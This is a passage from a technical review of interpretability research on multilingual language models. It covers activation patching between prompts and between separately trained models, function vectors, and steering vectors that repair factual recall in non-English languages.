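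In several cases, this experiment also kept the output language out of the donor prompts. The donor prompts for English definitions contained German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian, Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean. Those for French definitions contained English, Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish. A model can thus describe an averaged concept in a language that was absent from the donor prompts.

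However, the similarity score is a rough measure, because a vague or partly wrong definition may still score well if it is about the right thing. The small advantage of the averages could also, as before, arise merely because averaging reduces a language-specific remainder.

The definition results held in two other models, Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with different sets of languages. In one test, Gemma produced definitions in Estonian from donors in English, French, Chinese, German and Hindi. In the translation experiment, averaging over languages improved results in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B. Aya's developers trained it specifically to be multilingual, so the effect is not limited to models that learned mostly from English.

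Dumas and colleagues drew the concepts for all these tests from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, a simplified form of English. Things like books and lemons have close equivalents in every language tested. The language-specific part should be larger for culture-bound concepts, which the researchers left out. Körner and colleagues used a broader set that includes abstract and rare terms, but it contains only nouns.

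### Copying concepts between separate models

A multilingual model learns all its languages with one set of weights, which might be why translations of a word share a representation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan et al., 2026) tests whether joint training is necessary by copying hidden states between models of different languages. It uses Goldfish, a family of small models that covers 350 languages with a separate model for each. The models in the main tests share a 12-layer architecture with 125 million parameters, but each has its own vocabulary and training text.

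Supposedly monolingual collections usually contain some foreign text, so the researchers ran a language classifier on samples from the training data. For the eight non-English languages in their main analysis, at most 0.1% of the lines were English. That would be about 1 MB for each model, which they consider too little to explain their results.

Two separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinates. The direction that stands for FRANCE in the English model could stand for something unrelated in the German one, even if both models place FRANCE close to SPAIN and far from LEMON. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a rotation that turns the English model's vector space into the German one's. If the rows of $X$ are the English model's states for a set of sentences and the rows of $Y$ are the German model's states for their translations, the rotation is

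$$W^{\star} = \underset{W^{\top}W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2$$

The constraint $W^{\top}W = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. The researchers fitted one such map for each layer and each pair of languages, using about 5,000 translated sentences per pair and holding out a fifth for testing. In the final layer, a test sentence's rotated state was closest to the state of its translation 88.7% of the time, averaged over 36 language pairs. Without the rotation, the figure was 0.2%.

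They then used the same maps for patching. The English model received a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and the German model received a German prompt about another country. Following the design of Dumas and colleagues, they took the English model's states at the last token of the country name, rotated them, and wrote them over the German model's states at the country name in its prompt, from a chosen layer to the last. The 30 countries gave 870 combinations for each receiving language. They counted how often the patch made the capital of the country in the English prompt more probable.

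Across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese receiving models, rotated English states succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases. States from the receiving model itself, which need no rotation, succeeded in 76 to 98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states succeeded in close to the 50% expected by chance. Unrotated English states fell clearly below 50%.

The success rates count any increase in the probability of the donor's capital, even if another city remains the top answer, although Zhou and colleagues write that the patch flips the prediction to the donor's capital. For each language, they also chose the starting layer that gave the clearest result. When they fixed it at layer 2 for English and German, the rate for capitals fell from 85% to 79.7%. They tested six other kinds of facts with this setting. The table gives the success rates in percent.

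| Fact | Combinations | State from the German model | Rotated English state | Random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
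| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

Random vectors are a better baseline than 50%, because they do not always score 50%. The rotated states score higher than random vectors for every kind of fact, although the last two rows include very few cases. The researchers had fitted the rotation on whole sentences and did not adjust it for these prompts, so the rotation itself is unlikely to contain the answers.

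The failure of unrotated states conflicts with an earlier claim about the same family of models. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports in its abstract that states copied without any learned mapping steer the receiving model in semantically consistent directions, most strongly in the early and middle layers. The tasks may have differed, but the later experiment compares rotated and unrotated states on the same prompts. Its results favour the view that separately trained models arrange concepts similarly but in different coordinates.

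This makes the averaging result in Llama 2 more informative. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for five languages without rotating any of them. If Llama 2 arranged each language's concepts similarly but in different coordinates, the average should have been meaningless. The average worked, so translations of a word share directions in the model's vector space. Similar training text may be enough to produce the common arrangement, but the Goldfish results suggest that common coordinates require joint training.

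Shared initialisation could also explain transfer between the Goldfish models. Models start training with random weights, and two models that start with the same weights may end up with partly matching coordinates. Copied states could then work for reasons unrelated to concepts. The retrieval test gives little sign of this. With about 1,000 test sentences, the unrotated states matched the right translation only 0.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

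Shared initialisation could still make the models' arrangements of concepts more similar, which would make a rotation work better. To test for this, Zhou and colleagues compared five larger monolingual models from different research groups, with about a billion parameters each and several architectures among them. Their similarity measure, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotation, averaged 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for randomly paired ones. The similar arrangement therefore doesn't depend on shared initialisation. But they patched states only between Goldfish models, so shared initialisation could still account for part of the success rates there.

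## Swapping hidden states in prompts about facts

A translation prompt names its output language, and in Llama 2 the language reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does. A prompt such as "The capital of France is" doesn't name a language, so the model has to infer it from the wording. The model also has to work out which fact is needed to complete the prompt. Researchers divide a fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an answer (Paris).

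Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, copied last-position hidden states between prompts about facts to find the order in which information appears there. In the decoder-only models, the relation appeared first, then the output language, then the answer. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found in translation.

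### Models and prompts

Fierro and colleagues tested XGLM 7.5B, EuroLLM 9B and mT5-xl. The first two are decoder-only models like Llama 2, but their developers trained them on a more even mix of languages. mT5 has an encoder that processes the whole prompt and a decoder that generates the answer using the encoder's output.

The prompts came from mParaRel, a collection of facts with sentence templates in many languages. The researchers used English and ten other languages: Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Korean, Japanese, Hebrew, Persian and Arabic. They removed prompts that contain their own answer, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by". They patched only between prompts that the model answered correctly on its own, which left few prompts in some languages. XGLM correctly answered 43.7% of the English prompts, but only 5.1% of the Ukrainian ones and 6 of the 1,790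 Japanese ones.

The donor prompt was always in English. The researchers ran three kinds of pairs, each keeping one of the three components the same. The third row shows their template with Germany as the subject.

| Same in both prompts | Donor prompt and its answer | Receiving prompt and its answer | Possible mixed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | "The capital of France is": Paris | "The language spoken in Germany is": German | Berlin, French |
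| Relation | "France's capital is": Paris | "La capital de Alemania es": Berlín | Berlin, París |
| Subject | "Germany's capital is": Berlin | "El idioma oficial de Alemania es": alemán | Berlín, German |

Some answers, such as "Asia" in English and Spanish, are spelled the same in both languages. The researchers left these out when they counted answers that had changed language.

### Same language, different relation and subject

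About 1,000 pairs had both prompts in English. When the researchers patched XGLM, which has 32 layers, the answer changed to "Berlin" starting at layer 13 and to "Paris" by layer 22. The state at layer 13 therefore specifies that the answer should be a capital, but the later layers still take the country from the receiving prompt. In mT5, the two changes came at layers 16 and 18 of the decoder.

A second measurement supports the evidence for when "Paris" appears. The researchers converted the output of each layer's attention component into words and recorded where the model's final answer first ranked highest. For English prompts, the first peak was at layer 22 in XGLM and layer 18 in mT5, where patching also began to transfer the complete answer. If the state had contained "Paris" much earlier in a form that this readout misses, patching should have transferred it earlier too.

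In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) found the same order in four other decoder-only models, using only English prompts. In one example, he copied a state from a donor prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. Patches in the middle layers mostly produced "French", while patches in the late layers mostly produced "Japanese". In Llama 3 8B, the donor's relation took effect in more than 40% of cases from layer 10, and the donor's subject did so from layer 20. Raising the threshold to 50% shrank the gap from ten layers to six, but the relation came first in every model at all four thresholds he tried.

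Agarwal also copied the state at the subject's position. In the early layers, this changed the answer to the donor prompt's in 90 to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the last position did so in about 2%. The model therefore represents the subject early and moves the relevant information to the last position in later layers.

### Same relation, different language and subject

The second kind of pair shows when the model sets the output language. When the hidden state from an English prompt about France is patched into a Spanish prompt about Germany, an answer of "Berlin", in English, means the state has supplied the language but not yet the capital, while "París", in Spanish, means it has supplied the capital but not the language.

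The models often gave the receiving prompt's answer in English ("Berlin") but rarely gave the donor's answer in the receiving prompt's language ("París"). With Russian receiving prompts, XGLM did the first for 420 of 817 pairs and the second for 18 of 821. Across all ten languages, the second kind of answer never exceeded 9% in any of the three models.

These language flips appeared around the start of the layers where the models extract their answers (roughly layers 18 to 28 in XGLM and 16 to 22 in mT5). Patching at earlier layers left the answer in the receiving prompt's language. After the flip, the later layers took the output language from the copied state instead of the surrounding Spanish or Russian text.

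Patching XGLM between layers 10 and 20 also did little to lower the probability of the receiving prompt's original answer, and for some languages raised it. The relation is the same in both prompts, so the model could evidently use the English representation of "capital of" in place of the one it computed from the foreign prompt. Patches in the earliest layers usually lowered the probability. One likely reason is that these prompts end in different words, such as "is" and "es", whereas Dumas and colleagues' translation prompts all end in the same quotation mark.

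### Same subject, different language and relation

Both prompts in the second test ask for a capital, so the state that supplied English might have supplied "capital of, in English" as a single unit. In the third kind of pair, the relation and the language both differ, so the model's answer can show which it has received. "Berlín" answers the donor's relation in Spanish, while "German" answers the receiving prompt's relation in English.

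XGLM and EuroLLM usually gave the first kind of mixed answer. In XGLM, patching layers 15 to 21 produced this answer. At that depth, the hidden state contains the relation but doesn't yet determine the output language, so the model can apply "capital of" from an English prompt and still write in Spanish.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that produced the characteristic mixed answer in the second and third tests, for the seven languages with at least 35 usable pairs in every model.

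| Receiving language | Second test, answer in English: XGLM / EuroLLM / mT5 | Third test, donor's relation in the receiving language: XGLM / EuroLLM / mT5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 26.0 / 34.2 / 21.5 | 18.0 / 41.7 / 0.8 |
| Vietnamese | 34.4 / 16.1 / 20.2 | 9.1 / 3.9 / 1.0 |
| Turkish | 16.4 / 25.4 / 26.2 | 36.4 / 56.9 / 2.9 |
| Russian | 51.4 / 63.5 / 36.1 | 64.8 / 61.7 / 6.3 |
| Ukrainian | 21.3 / 62.5 / 31.8 | 17.1 / 66.0 / 3.7 |
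| Korean | 47.1 / 75.7 / 32.3 | 41.3 / 71.4 / 2.4 |
| Arabic | 39.5 / 65.7 / 31.9 | 40.1 / 52.8 / 1.9 |

The second test used between 743 and 991 pairs per cell. The third used far fewer, with only 35 for Ukrainian in XGLM, so its percentages are much less certain. Many pairs in both tests never gave a mixed answer, possibly because the pieces arrived too close together for a patch at one layer to separate them.

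mT5 almost never expressed the donor's relation in the receiving language. Fierro and colleagues conclude that its relation and output language reach the last position at about the same depth, between layers 15 and 21 for the relation and 15 and 19 for the language. They suggest that the architecture is responsible. mT5's decoder sees the same finished encoder output at every layer, so it has no reason to fetch the pieces in stages. In a decoder-only model, the states at earlier positions are still changing from layer to layer, and it may pay to collect each piece when it is ready.

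This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one encoder-decoder model. The researchers leave open whether mT5 ties relation and language together or only moves them at the same time. In the third test, mT5 gave the other mixed answer, the receiving prompt's relation in English, for 7.5 to 25.9% of pairs, depending on the language. That would be hard to explain if relation and language were always tied together.

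### Why an English state works on a Spanish subject

Fierro and colleagues interpret the last position's state, just before the answer appears, as a function vector. It specifies what to look up and in which language to answer, and the later layers apply it to the subject. If $F_{r,\ell}$ stands for looking up relation $r$ and answering in language $\ell$, the second test amounts to

$$F_{\text{capital},\,\text{English}}(\text{Alemania}) = \text{"Berlin"}$$

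The function comes from the English donor and its input from the Spanish text, so this can only work if a function built from English text can use the states at "Alemania". Fierro and colleagues find that it can. In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the subject's hidden states, and this step seems to be independent of language. Language matters later, when the model extracts an answer from those states.

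Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They built the vectors from prompts with examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and added them to prompts with no examples. On test words that the models could handle when given ten examples, this raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation that the later layers carry out, rather than containing the answers itself.

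Fierro and colleagues copied a whole hidden state from a single prompt instead of building a vector in this way, so what they copied could contain more than the relation. But the third test shows that the model can use the relation without the donor's output language if the patch comes early enough.

Some evidence also suggests that function vectors built in different languages are nearly the same. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from examples in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Their cosine similarities were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3 8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. High similarity could partly reflect things that all such vectors share, like the prompt format. Stronger evidence is that vectors from one language remained effective when the researchers added them to prompts in another. The task was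 to classify emotions, which may work differently from recalling facts.

### Is the order really the opposite of translation?

The phrase "the opposite order" overstates the disagreement between the two sets of experiments. "Limone" in the translation swap and "Berlin" in the second fact test both express the receiving prompt's content in the donor's language. The reverse, the donor's content in the receiving prompt's language, never occurred in translation and was rare with facts. In both tasks, then, the output language reaches the last position earlier than the content does.

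Prompts about facts differ from translation prompts in the relation, which comes before the output language in XGLM and EuroLLM. If the relation counts as content, some content comes before the language in prompts about facts, but none does in translation.

One way to reconcile the results is to treat the output language as part of the task in a translation prompt. "Translate into Italian" and "translate into Chinese" are different tasks because they differ in language. In a prompt about a capital, the task is to name the capital, and the model needs the language only when it is about to turn the answer into a word. Dumas and colleagues suggest that a function vector carries the output language in translation, which fits this reading.

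This reading explains why the language can arrive early in one case and later in the other, and it is also consistent with the layer depths. The output language takes effect from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 2's translation prompts, and the relation from layer 13 of 32 in XGLM's fact prompts, so the information that defines the task arrives at a relative depth of about 0.4 in both. This match could be a coincidence, since it comes from two different models.

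However, the translation swap could not have detected a relation that arrives before the language. The donor and receiving prompts both contain the instruction to translate, so a patch leaves it unchanged. That instruction might, for example, reach the last position at layer 8, followed by the language at layer 12 and the concept at layer 16, which would be the same order as with facts.

A swap between different tasks could test this. The donor prompt might ask for the Italian translation of a German word, and the receiving prompt for the opposite of a French word in Chinese. If patching some layer made the model translate the French word into Chinese, that would suggest that the relation arrives before the output language in translation too. If the model always switched to translating and to Italian together, the relation and the language would either arrive at the same depth or not be represented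 separately.

Other differences between the experiments could also matter. The translation prompts have five solved examples and name both languages in labels, while the fact prompts are single sentences. The models also differ, and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) suggests that this may affect the results. Patching translation prompts in Aya Expanse switched the output language and the word's part of speech at the same layer, 15, but the two seemed less closely tied in mGPT and Llama 3. A fair comparison would run both tasks in one model, with prompts that end in the same way. Qian and Scherrer come closer to this by patching translation prompts and multiple-choice questions at a fixed part of the template, although choosing an option is not the same as recalling a fact.

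Even if the output language is part of the translation task, the model could store it separately from the rest of the task. *Translation Heads* compares the attention heads that matter most for the output language with those that matter most for preserving a sentence's meaning. The top 5% in each group had a Jaccard index of 0.13, so a little under a quarter of the heads in each group were also in the other.

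*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* built translation vectors from English paired with Spanish, German or French and added them to prompts in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya. The correct translations moved up the models' rankings in all ten languages tested, including Hindi and Japanese, which suggests that a vector built from English and French does not mainly specify French. Depending on the model, six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same for every translation direction.

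The way they selected the heads may account for some of this. They looked for heads that restore the right answer after the translations in the examples are shuffled. An English-French prompt still has only French words on the right after this shuffle, so a head that only signals "answer in French" would make little difference and score low. The method therefore favours heads that carry the instruction to translate. A higher rank is also a weak test, since a word can climb thousands of places without becoming the model's answer. But Feucht and colleagues changed the output language by copying the outputs of function vector heads, so such heads can carry the language too. The safest conclusion is that the instruction to translate and the choice of language are at least partly separate, and that nobody has yet measured which reaches the last position first.

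### Repairing facts that the model recalls only in English

If a model can apply a relation expressed in English to a subject named in another language, adding what an English prompt would have supplied might improve its answers in other languages. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tried something close to this in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. They wrote prompts for 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, covering ten relations such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument.

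The model answered only 21.3% of the 2,385 non-English prompts correctly. To see where the others went wrong, the researchers applied the logit lens at layer 21, where the English answer tends to rank first when the model gets a fact right. They divided the 1,877 errors into two groups:

- In 21.7%, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the final answer was wrong. Lu and colleagues attribute these errors to a failed conversion from English into the output language.
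- In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer did not rank first at layer 21. They attribute these errors to failed recall.

The split is fairly stable when measured at layers 22 to 25, but at layer 26 the first group would make up 51% of the errors. The scheme also doesn't fit 123 of the 508 correct answers (about a quarter), where the English answer did not rank first at layer 21. The model may therefore sometimes reach an answer without an English stage that the logit lens can detect.

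Lu and colleagues describe the model finding the answer in English and then translating it, whereas Fierro and colleagues found that the output language arrives before the answer. These findings may be compatible, because a state that looks English through the logit lens could also contain an instruction to write in Spanish. The two studies would then describe different properties of the same layers, namely what the logit lens can read there and what patching can transfer.

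For the conversion errors, the researchers built a steering vector by averaging the last position's hidden state over prompts that explicitly ask for a translation and subtracting the average over fact prompts. They added this vector at layer 21.

The model seemed able to do better, because it translated 56.1% of the same answers correctly when asked directly. When the English answer was right at layer 21, the vector raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged over the five languages.

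For the recall errors, they averaged the states over prompts with five solved examples, across all relations and languages, and added this second vector at layer 3 with a strength of 2. When they combined the vectors, they moved the first to layer 25. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
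| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

Lu and colleagues report a combined gain of 37.6 percentage points for the weakest language and 19.0 on average. The gains calculated from the table are slightly higher, at 39.4 points for Chinese and 20.8 on average for the five non-English languages. Most of the gain is in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while French barely changes.

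The researchers argue that the recall vector makes the model use its mechanism for recalling facts in English more fully. As evidence, they disabled the five attention heads that matter most for each relation in English. Without the vector, this hurt performance on non-English prompts the model had answered correctly but had little effect on those it had answered incorrectly. With the vector added, disabling the same heads also hurt performance on the prompts it had previously answered incorrectly.

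But the recall vector also raised accuracy by 11 points in English, where the model should already be using that machinery. Without examples, a prompt may not make clear that it calls for a short factual answer. The recall vector is averaged over prompts with examples, so part of its effect may come from supplying that information. Similarly, the translation vector might work partly by making non-English words more likely in general.

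Combining the vectors beat a three-step method in which the model translates the question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. Fine-tuning the model on the training facts and putting five solved examples in the prompt each gave higher overall accuracy than combining the vectors did. The vectors are therefore more useful as evidence about where recall fails than as a way to fix it, and that evidence comes from a single model.

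## Patching whole-sentence generation with control donors

When a copied state changes a model's output, it may have supplied the specific content, or only something that any similar prompt would have supplied, such as the output language. Qian and Scherrer distinguish these two cases by repeating each patch with donor states that cannot contain that content. They also have the model generate a whole translated sentence, whereas Dumas and colleagues scored a single token.

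In the three models tested, English transfers first, content follows one layer later, and most other languages transfer much later. This delay is surprising because Italian transferred into a Chinese prompt at mid-depth in the word-translation swap.

### The same sentence in two translation directions

The sentences come mainly from FLORES+, a collection of the same texts in many languages. For each test, Qian and Scherrer chose two translation directions and kept the sentences that the model translated well in one and badly in the other. They took the donor prompt from the successful direction and the receiving prompt from the failed one. Both prompts express the same content, so the donor's state might contain what the failed translation lacked.

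They judged success with xCOMET-XL, a neural network that rates a translation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the original and with a human translation. The cut-offs varied between pairs, but the two in each pair were at least 0.10 apart. The 22 pairs of directions fall into three groups:

- In seven pairs, only the input language differs, as with Kashmiri into English and Hindi into English. The output language cannot flip, so these pairs test for content.
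- In nine pairs, only the output language differs, as with English into Swedish and English into Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. The input sentence is identical, so these pairs test for language.
- In six pairs, both languages differ, as with Kashmiri into Chinese and Hindi into English.

Each prompt contains five translated examples, the sentence to translate, and the name of the output language followed by a colon. The researchers patch the hidden state at that colon, one vector of 2,560 numbers in Gemma, only while the model computes the first token of its translation. When the model generates the later tokens, it can still attend to the altered states at the colon.

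A second task uses Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages drawn from FLORES. For nine language pairs, the researchers kept the questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in the other. Each answer is a single letter from A to D, so the task doesn't require judging translation quality.

They ran both tasks on the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

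### Four donors for one receiving prompt

For one of the pairs, Gemma translated 500 sentences badly from Kashmiri into Chinese and well from Hindi into English. Suppose one of these sentences reports a flood. The receiving prompt ends with that sentence in Kashmiri and the label "Chinese:", and the donor prompt ends with it in Hindi and the label "English:". If a patch produces a good English sentence about the flood, the copied state may have supplied the language, the content, or both. Qian and Scherrer therefore compare four donors.

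| Donor | What the researchers insert | What it can supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched | The state from the flood sentence's own Hindi-to-English prompt | English and the flood |
| Shuffled | The state from another sentence's Hindi-to-English prompt | English and the wrong content |
| Mean | The average state over all the Hindi-to-English prompts | English and anything else these prompts share |
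| Mean difference | That average minus the average Kashmiri-to-Chinese state, added to the receiving state | The same, without erasing the receiving state |

The matched and shuffled states come from prompts for the same translation direction, so any difference between their effects must come from the sentence. If both work equally well, the effect does not depend on the sentence. The shuffled state could do harm because it carries the wrong sentence, a problem the mean donor avoids. Averaging shortens a vector, so the researchers rescale the mean to the usual length to keep it from failing just because it is weak. Adding the mean difference, which is a steering vector, tests whether a single direction in activation space is enough.

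### Scoring quality and language

The main score is chrF++, which counts the sequences of characters and words that a translation shares with a human reference. It uses sequences of up to six characters and up to two words. If $P$ is the share of the model's sequences that occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that the model produced, each averaged over the sequence lengths, then

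$$\text{chrF++} = 100 \cdot \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to $R$. Because the score counts parts of words, a translation with the right word in the wrong grammatical form still gets partial credit. A Chinese translation scores close to zero against an English reference, so a jump in the score against the donor's reference usually indicates a language flip.

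Qian and Scherrer also identified the output language with the fastText classifier. Because this kind of classifier can confuse related languages in short texts, they counted distinctive characters too, such as æ and ø for Norwegian and ä and ö for Swedish. An output counts as flipped from the first layer at which at least half of these characters belong to the donor's language. The onset for a pair of directions is the median of these layers across the outputs that flipped.

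### A switch to English without any content

In six of the pairs, the donor's output language is English and the receiving prompt's is a different language. These pairs contain 980 sentences for Gemma. Patching before layer 15 raised chrF++ against the English reference by less than 2 points with every donor. The table shows the gains at the next two layers.

| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
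| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

The results for all four donors jumped together, and the matched state did no better than the state from a different sentence. Depending on the pair, 68 to 94% of the outputs were in English. With the shuffled donor, the English output still resembled the reference for the receiving prompt's sentence. The copied state had supplied English, and the later layers had taken the content from the receiving prompt, as they did for the single word "limone".

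Qian and Scherrer describe the signal at this depth as an English default. The patches alone do not establish that, because all the donor prompts in these six pairs request English, so they also applied the logit lens to unpatched prompts. In prompts for translating English into Nynorsk, English function words had 1.2% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% at layer 33. Gemma thus seems to pass through an English stage before producing Nynorsk.

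This evidence has weaknesses. The input sentences in these prompts are in English, which could explain some of the English words, and the logit lens is known to be biased towards English. English words are also barely readable at layer 16, where the patch already works.

*Translation Heads* better supports the idea that English is a fallback. In Gemma 3 12B, zeroing the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the output language made the model mix several languages within a sentence when translating out of English. When translating into English, the model still wrote English, but the translations got worse.

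The patching results also allow a slightly different interpretation, which Qian and Scherrer do not propose. Gemma may determine at layer 16 whether to write English, and only later which other language to write. If every prompt produced the same English signal at this layer, copying that signal from one prompt to another would change nothing, so the states must already differ in some way that matters for English.

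### Content one layer later

The seven pairs with the same output language contain 1,403 sentences for Gemma. At layer 17, the matched donor raised chrF++ by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35 and the mean donor by 0.34. Qian and Scherrer calculated the gap between the matched and shuffled donors sentence by sentence and found that it was 4.43 points, compared with 0.43 one layer earlier. The gap persists up to layer 32.

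Most of this gap comes from the damage done by the wrong sentence, and the rest comes from repairing the failed translation. The gap is still good evidence that the patch carries content, because the mean donor also overwrites the receiving state but does little damage, so the harm must come from the wrong sentence's content. The repair may be small because the patch directly affects only the first token, and the model still has to translate the rest from a text it processes poorly.

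The pairs with English donors show the same onset. The switch to English is complete at layer 16, and the matched donor begins to outperform the shuffled one at layer 17, with gains of 36.1 and 31.8 points. The two effects are additive.

The change is much larger in reading comprehension. With the matched donor, accuracy over 943 questions rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, accuracy levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The share of questions on which the patched model gave the same answer as in the donor prompt rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

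In both tasks, content arrives at layer 17, which Qian and Scherrer interpret as evidence that the layer is a property of the model and not of translation. However, "content" may mean different things in the two tasks. The copied state might contain only the choice of B over the other letters in reading comprehension, and mainly the beginning of the sentence in translation. The results show at which layer information specific to the item can transfer, but they don't show that the state represents the meaning of a whole sentence or passage.

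### Other languages transfer late and seldom

When the donor's output language is not English, flips in Gemma mostly begin at layers 22 to 24 and are less frequent, especially between related languages. The table shows the largest share of outputs that flipped at any single layer with the matched donor.

| Output language of the receiving prompt | Output language of the donor prompt | Outputs that flipped |
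| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese, Russian or Nynorsk | English | 68–94% |
| Khmer | Chinese | 44% |
| Khmer | Hindi | 42% |
| Nynorsk | Swedish | 12% |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 8% |

The logit lens also shows a change at this depth. In unpatched prompts for translating English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had 5 to 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. In prompts for translating into Chinese, the probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24.

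But in Llama 2, patching could transfer the output language long before the logit lens could reveal it, so the logit lens cannot rule out that Gemma's output language is set before layer 24.

The flips that begin at layers 15 to 17 go into other languages as well as English, which matters for the comparison with the word-translation swap. Qian and Scherrer describe them as flips into high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) in Latin script. This group appears to include German, the donor's output language in one pair whose receiving prompt asks for Chinese.

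Kashmiri is the other exception. When the receiving prompt asks for Kashmiri, all four donors take effect together at layer 17. Gemma can barely write Kashmiri (its average xCOMET-XL score is 0.13), so Qian and Scherrer suggest that almost any foreign signal overrides it. The donors' output languages in these pairs include Russian and Ukrainian, which appear nowhere in the receiving prompts, so the copied state must have supplied them. A language other than English can evidently transfer at layer 17 if the signal for the requested language is weak.

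### The same order in three models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the whole procedure on Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the onset layers, with relative depth in brackets.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 (0.47) | 18 (0.56) | 13 (0.41) |
| Content | 17 (0.50) | 19 (0.59) | 14 (0.44) |
| Specific non-English language | 24 (0.71) | 28 (0.88) | 24 (0.75) |
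| Matched minus shuffled, chrF++, at the switch to English | −0.02 | +0.95 | +0.74 |
| Matched minus shuffled, chrF++, at the content onset | +4.43 | +3.63 | +2.06 |
| Reading comprehension accuracy, matched / shuffled | 0.87 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.23 |

English comes one layer before content in every model. In Qwen, the matched donor's small advantage at the switch to English could be due to chance. In Llama, this advantage is statistically significant but is only 1.6% of the 46.6-point total effect. Llama also moves towards English gradually over layers 10 to 13, which makes its two stages harder to separate. The order is therefore more reliable than the one-layer distance.

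The evidence for a late onset in other languages is weaker. The figures in the table come only from two closely related pairs, Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. In Gemma, patching at even the best layer flipped only about 18 of 148 outputs (12%) and 12 of 151 (8%). For Llama, the two pairs contain just 46 and 45 sentences before any selection for flips. The models may well determine most languages late, but flips are hardest to observe in these pairs.

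### Looking for the signals among sparse features

The mean difference donor had shown that adding a single direction is enough to cause the switch to English. Qian and Scherrer next asked whether a few sparse autoencoder features are responsible for the switch. They measured how much of that direction the 50 most relevant features reproduce, as a share of its squared length. This share was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. The features therefore capture the English direction worst at the layers where it takes effect. Using 100 features raised the share at layer 15 only to 0.54.

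To test the features causally, the researchers

1. removed the active features that they had linked to the receiving prompt's direction;
2. added features that they had linked to the donor prompt's direction;
3. did both at once.

A manual check that each selected feature responds to the relevant language left three to seven features per layer. At the onset layer, copying the matched state, copying the mean state or adding the mean difference turned 76 to 97% of outputs into English. All three feature edits left the share of English outputs at 0 to 5%, the same as without intervention. Using up to 100 features, a smaller dictionary or four times the strength made no difference.

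Related languages showed the opposite pattern. In the Nynorsk and Swedish example, a few features reproduce almost the whole difference between the two languages, but neither these features nor the complete donor state reliably changes the output. In a test with Ukrainian and Russian as input languages and English as the donor's output language, patching the complete state at the same layer flipped 76% of outputs. A patch at this position and depth can therefore change the output language, but it does so less reliably between closely related languages.

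A failed feature edit is only as informative as the dictionary is accurate. If $\hat{h}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the state $h$, Qian and Scherrer measure its accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

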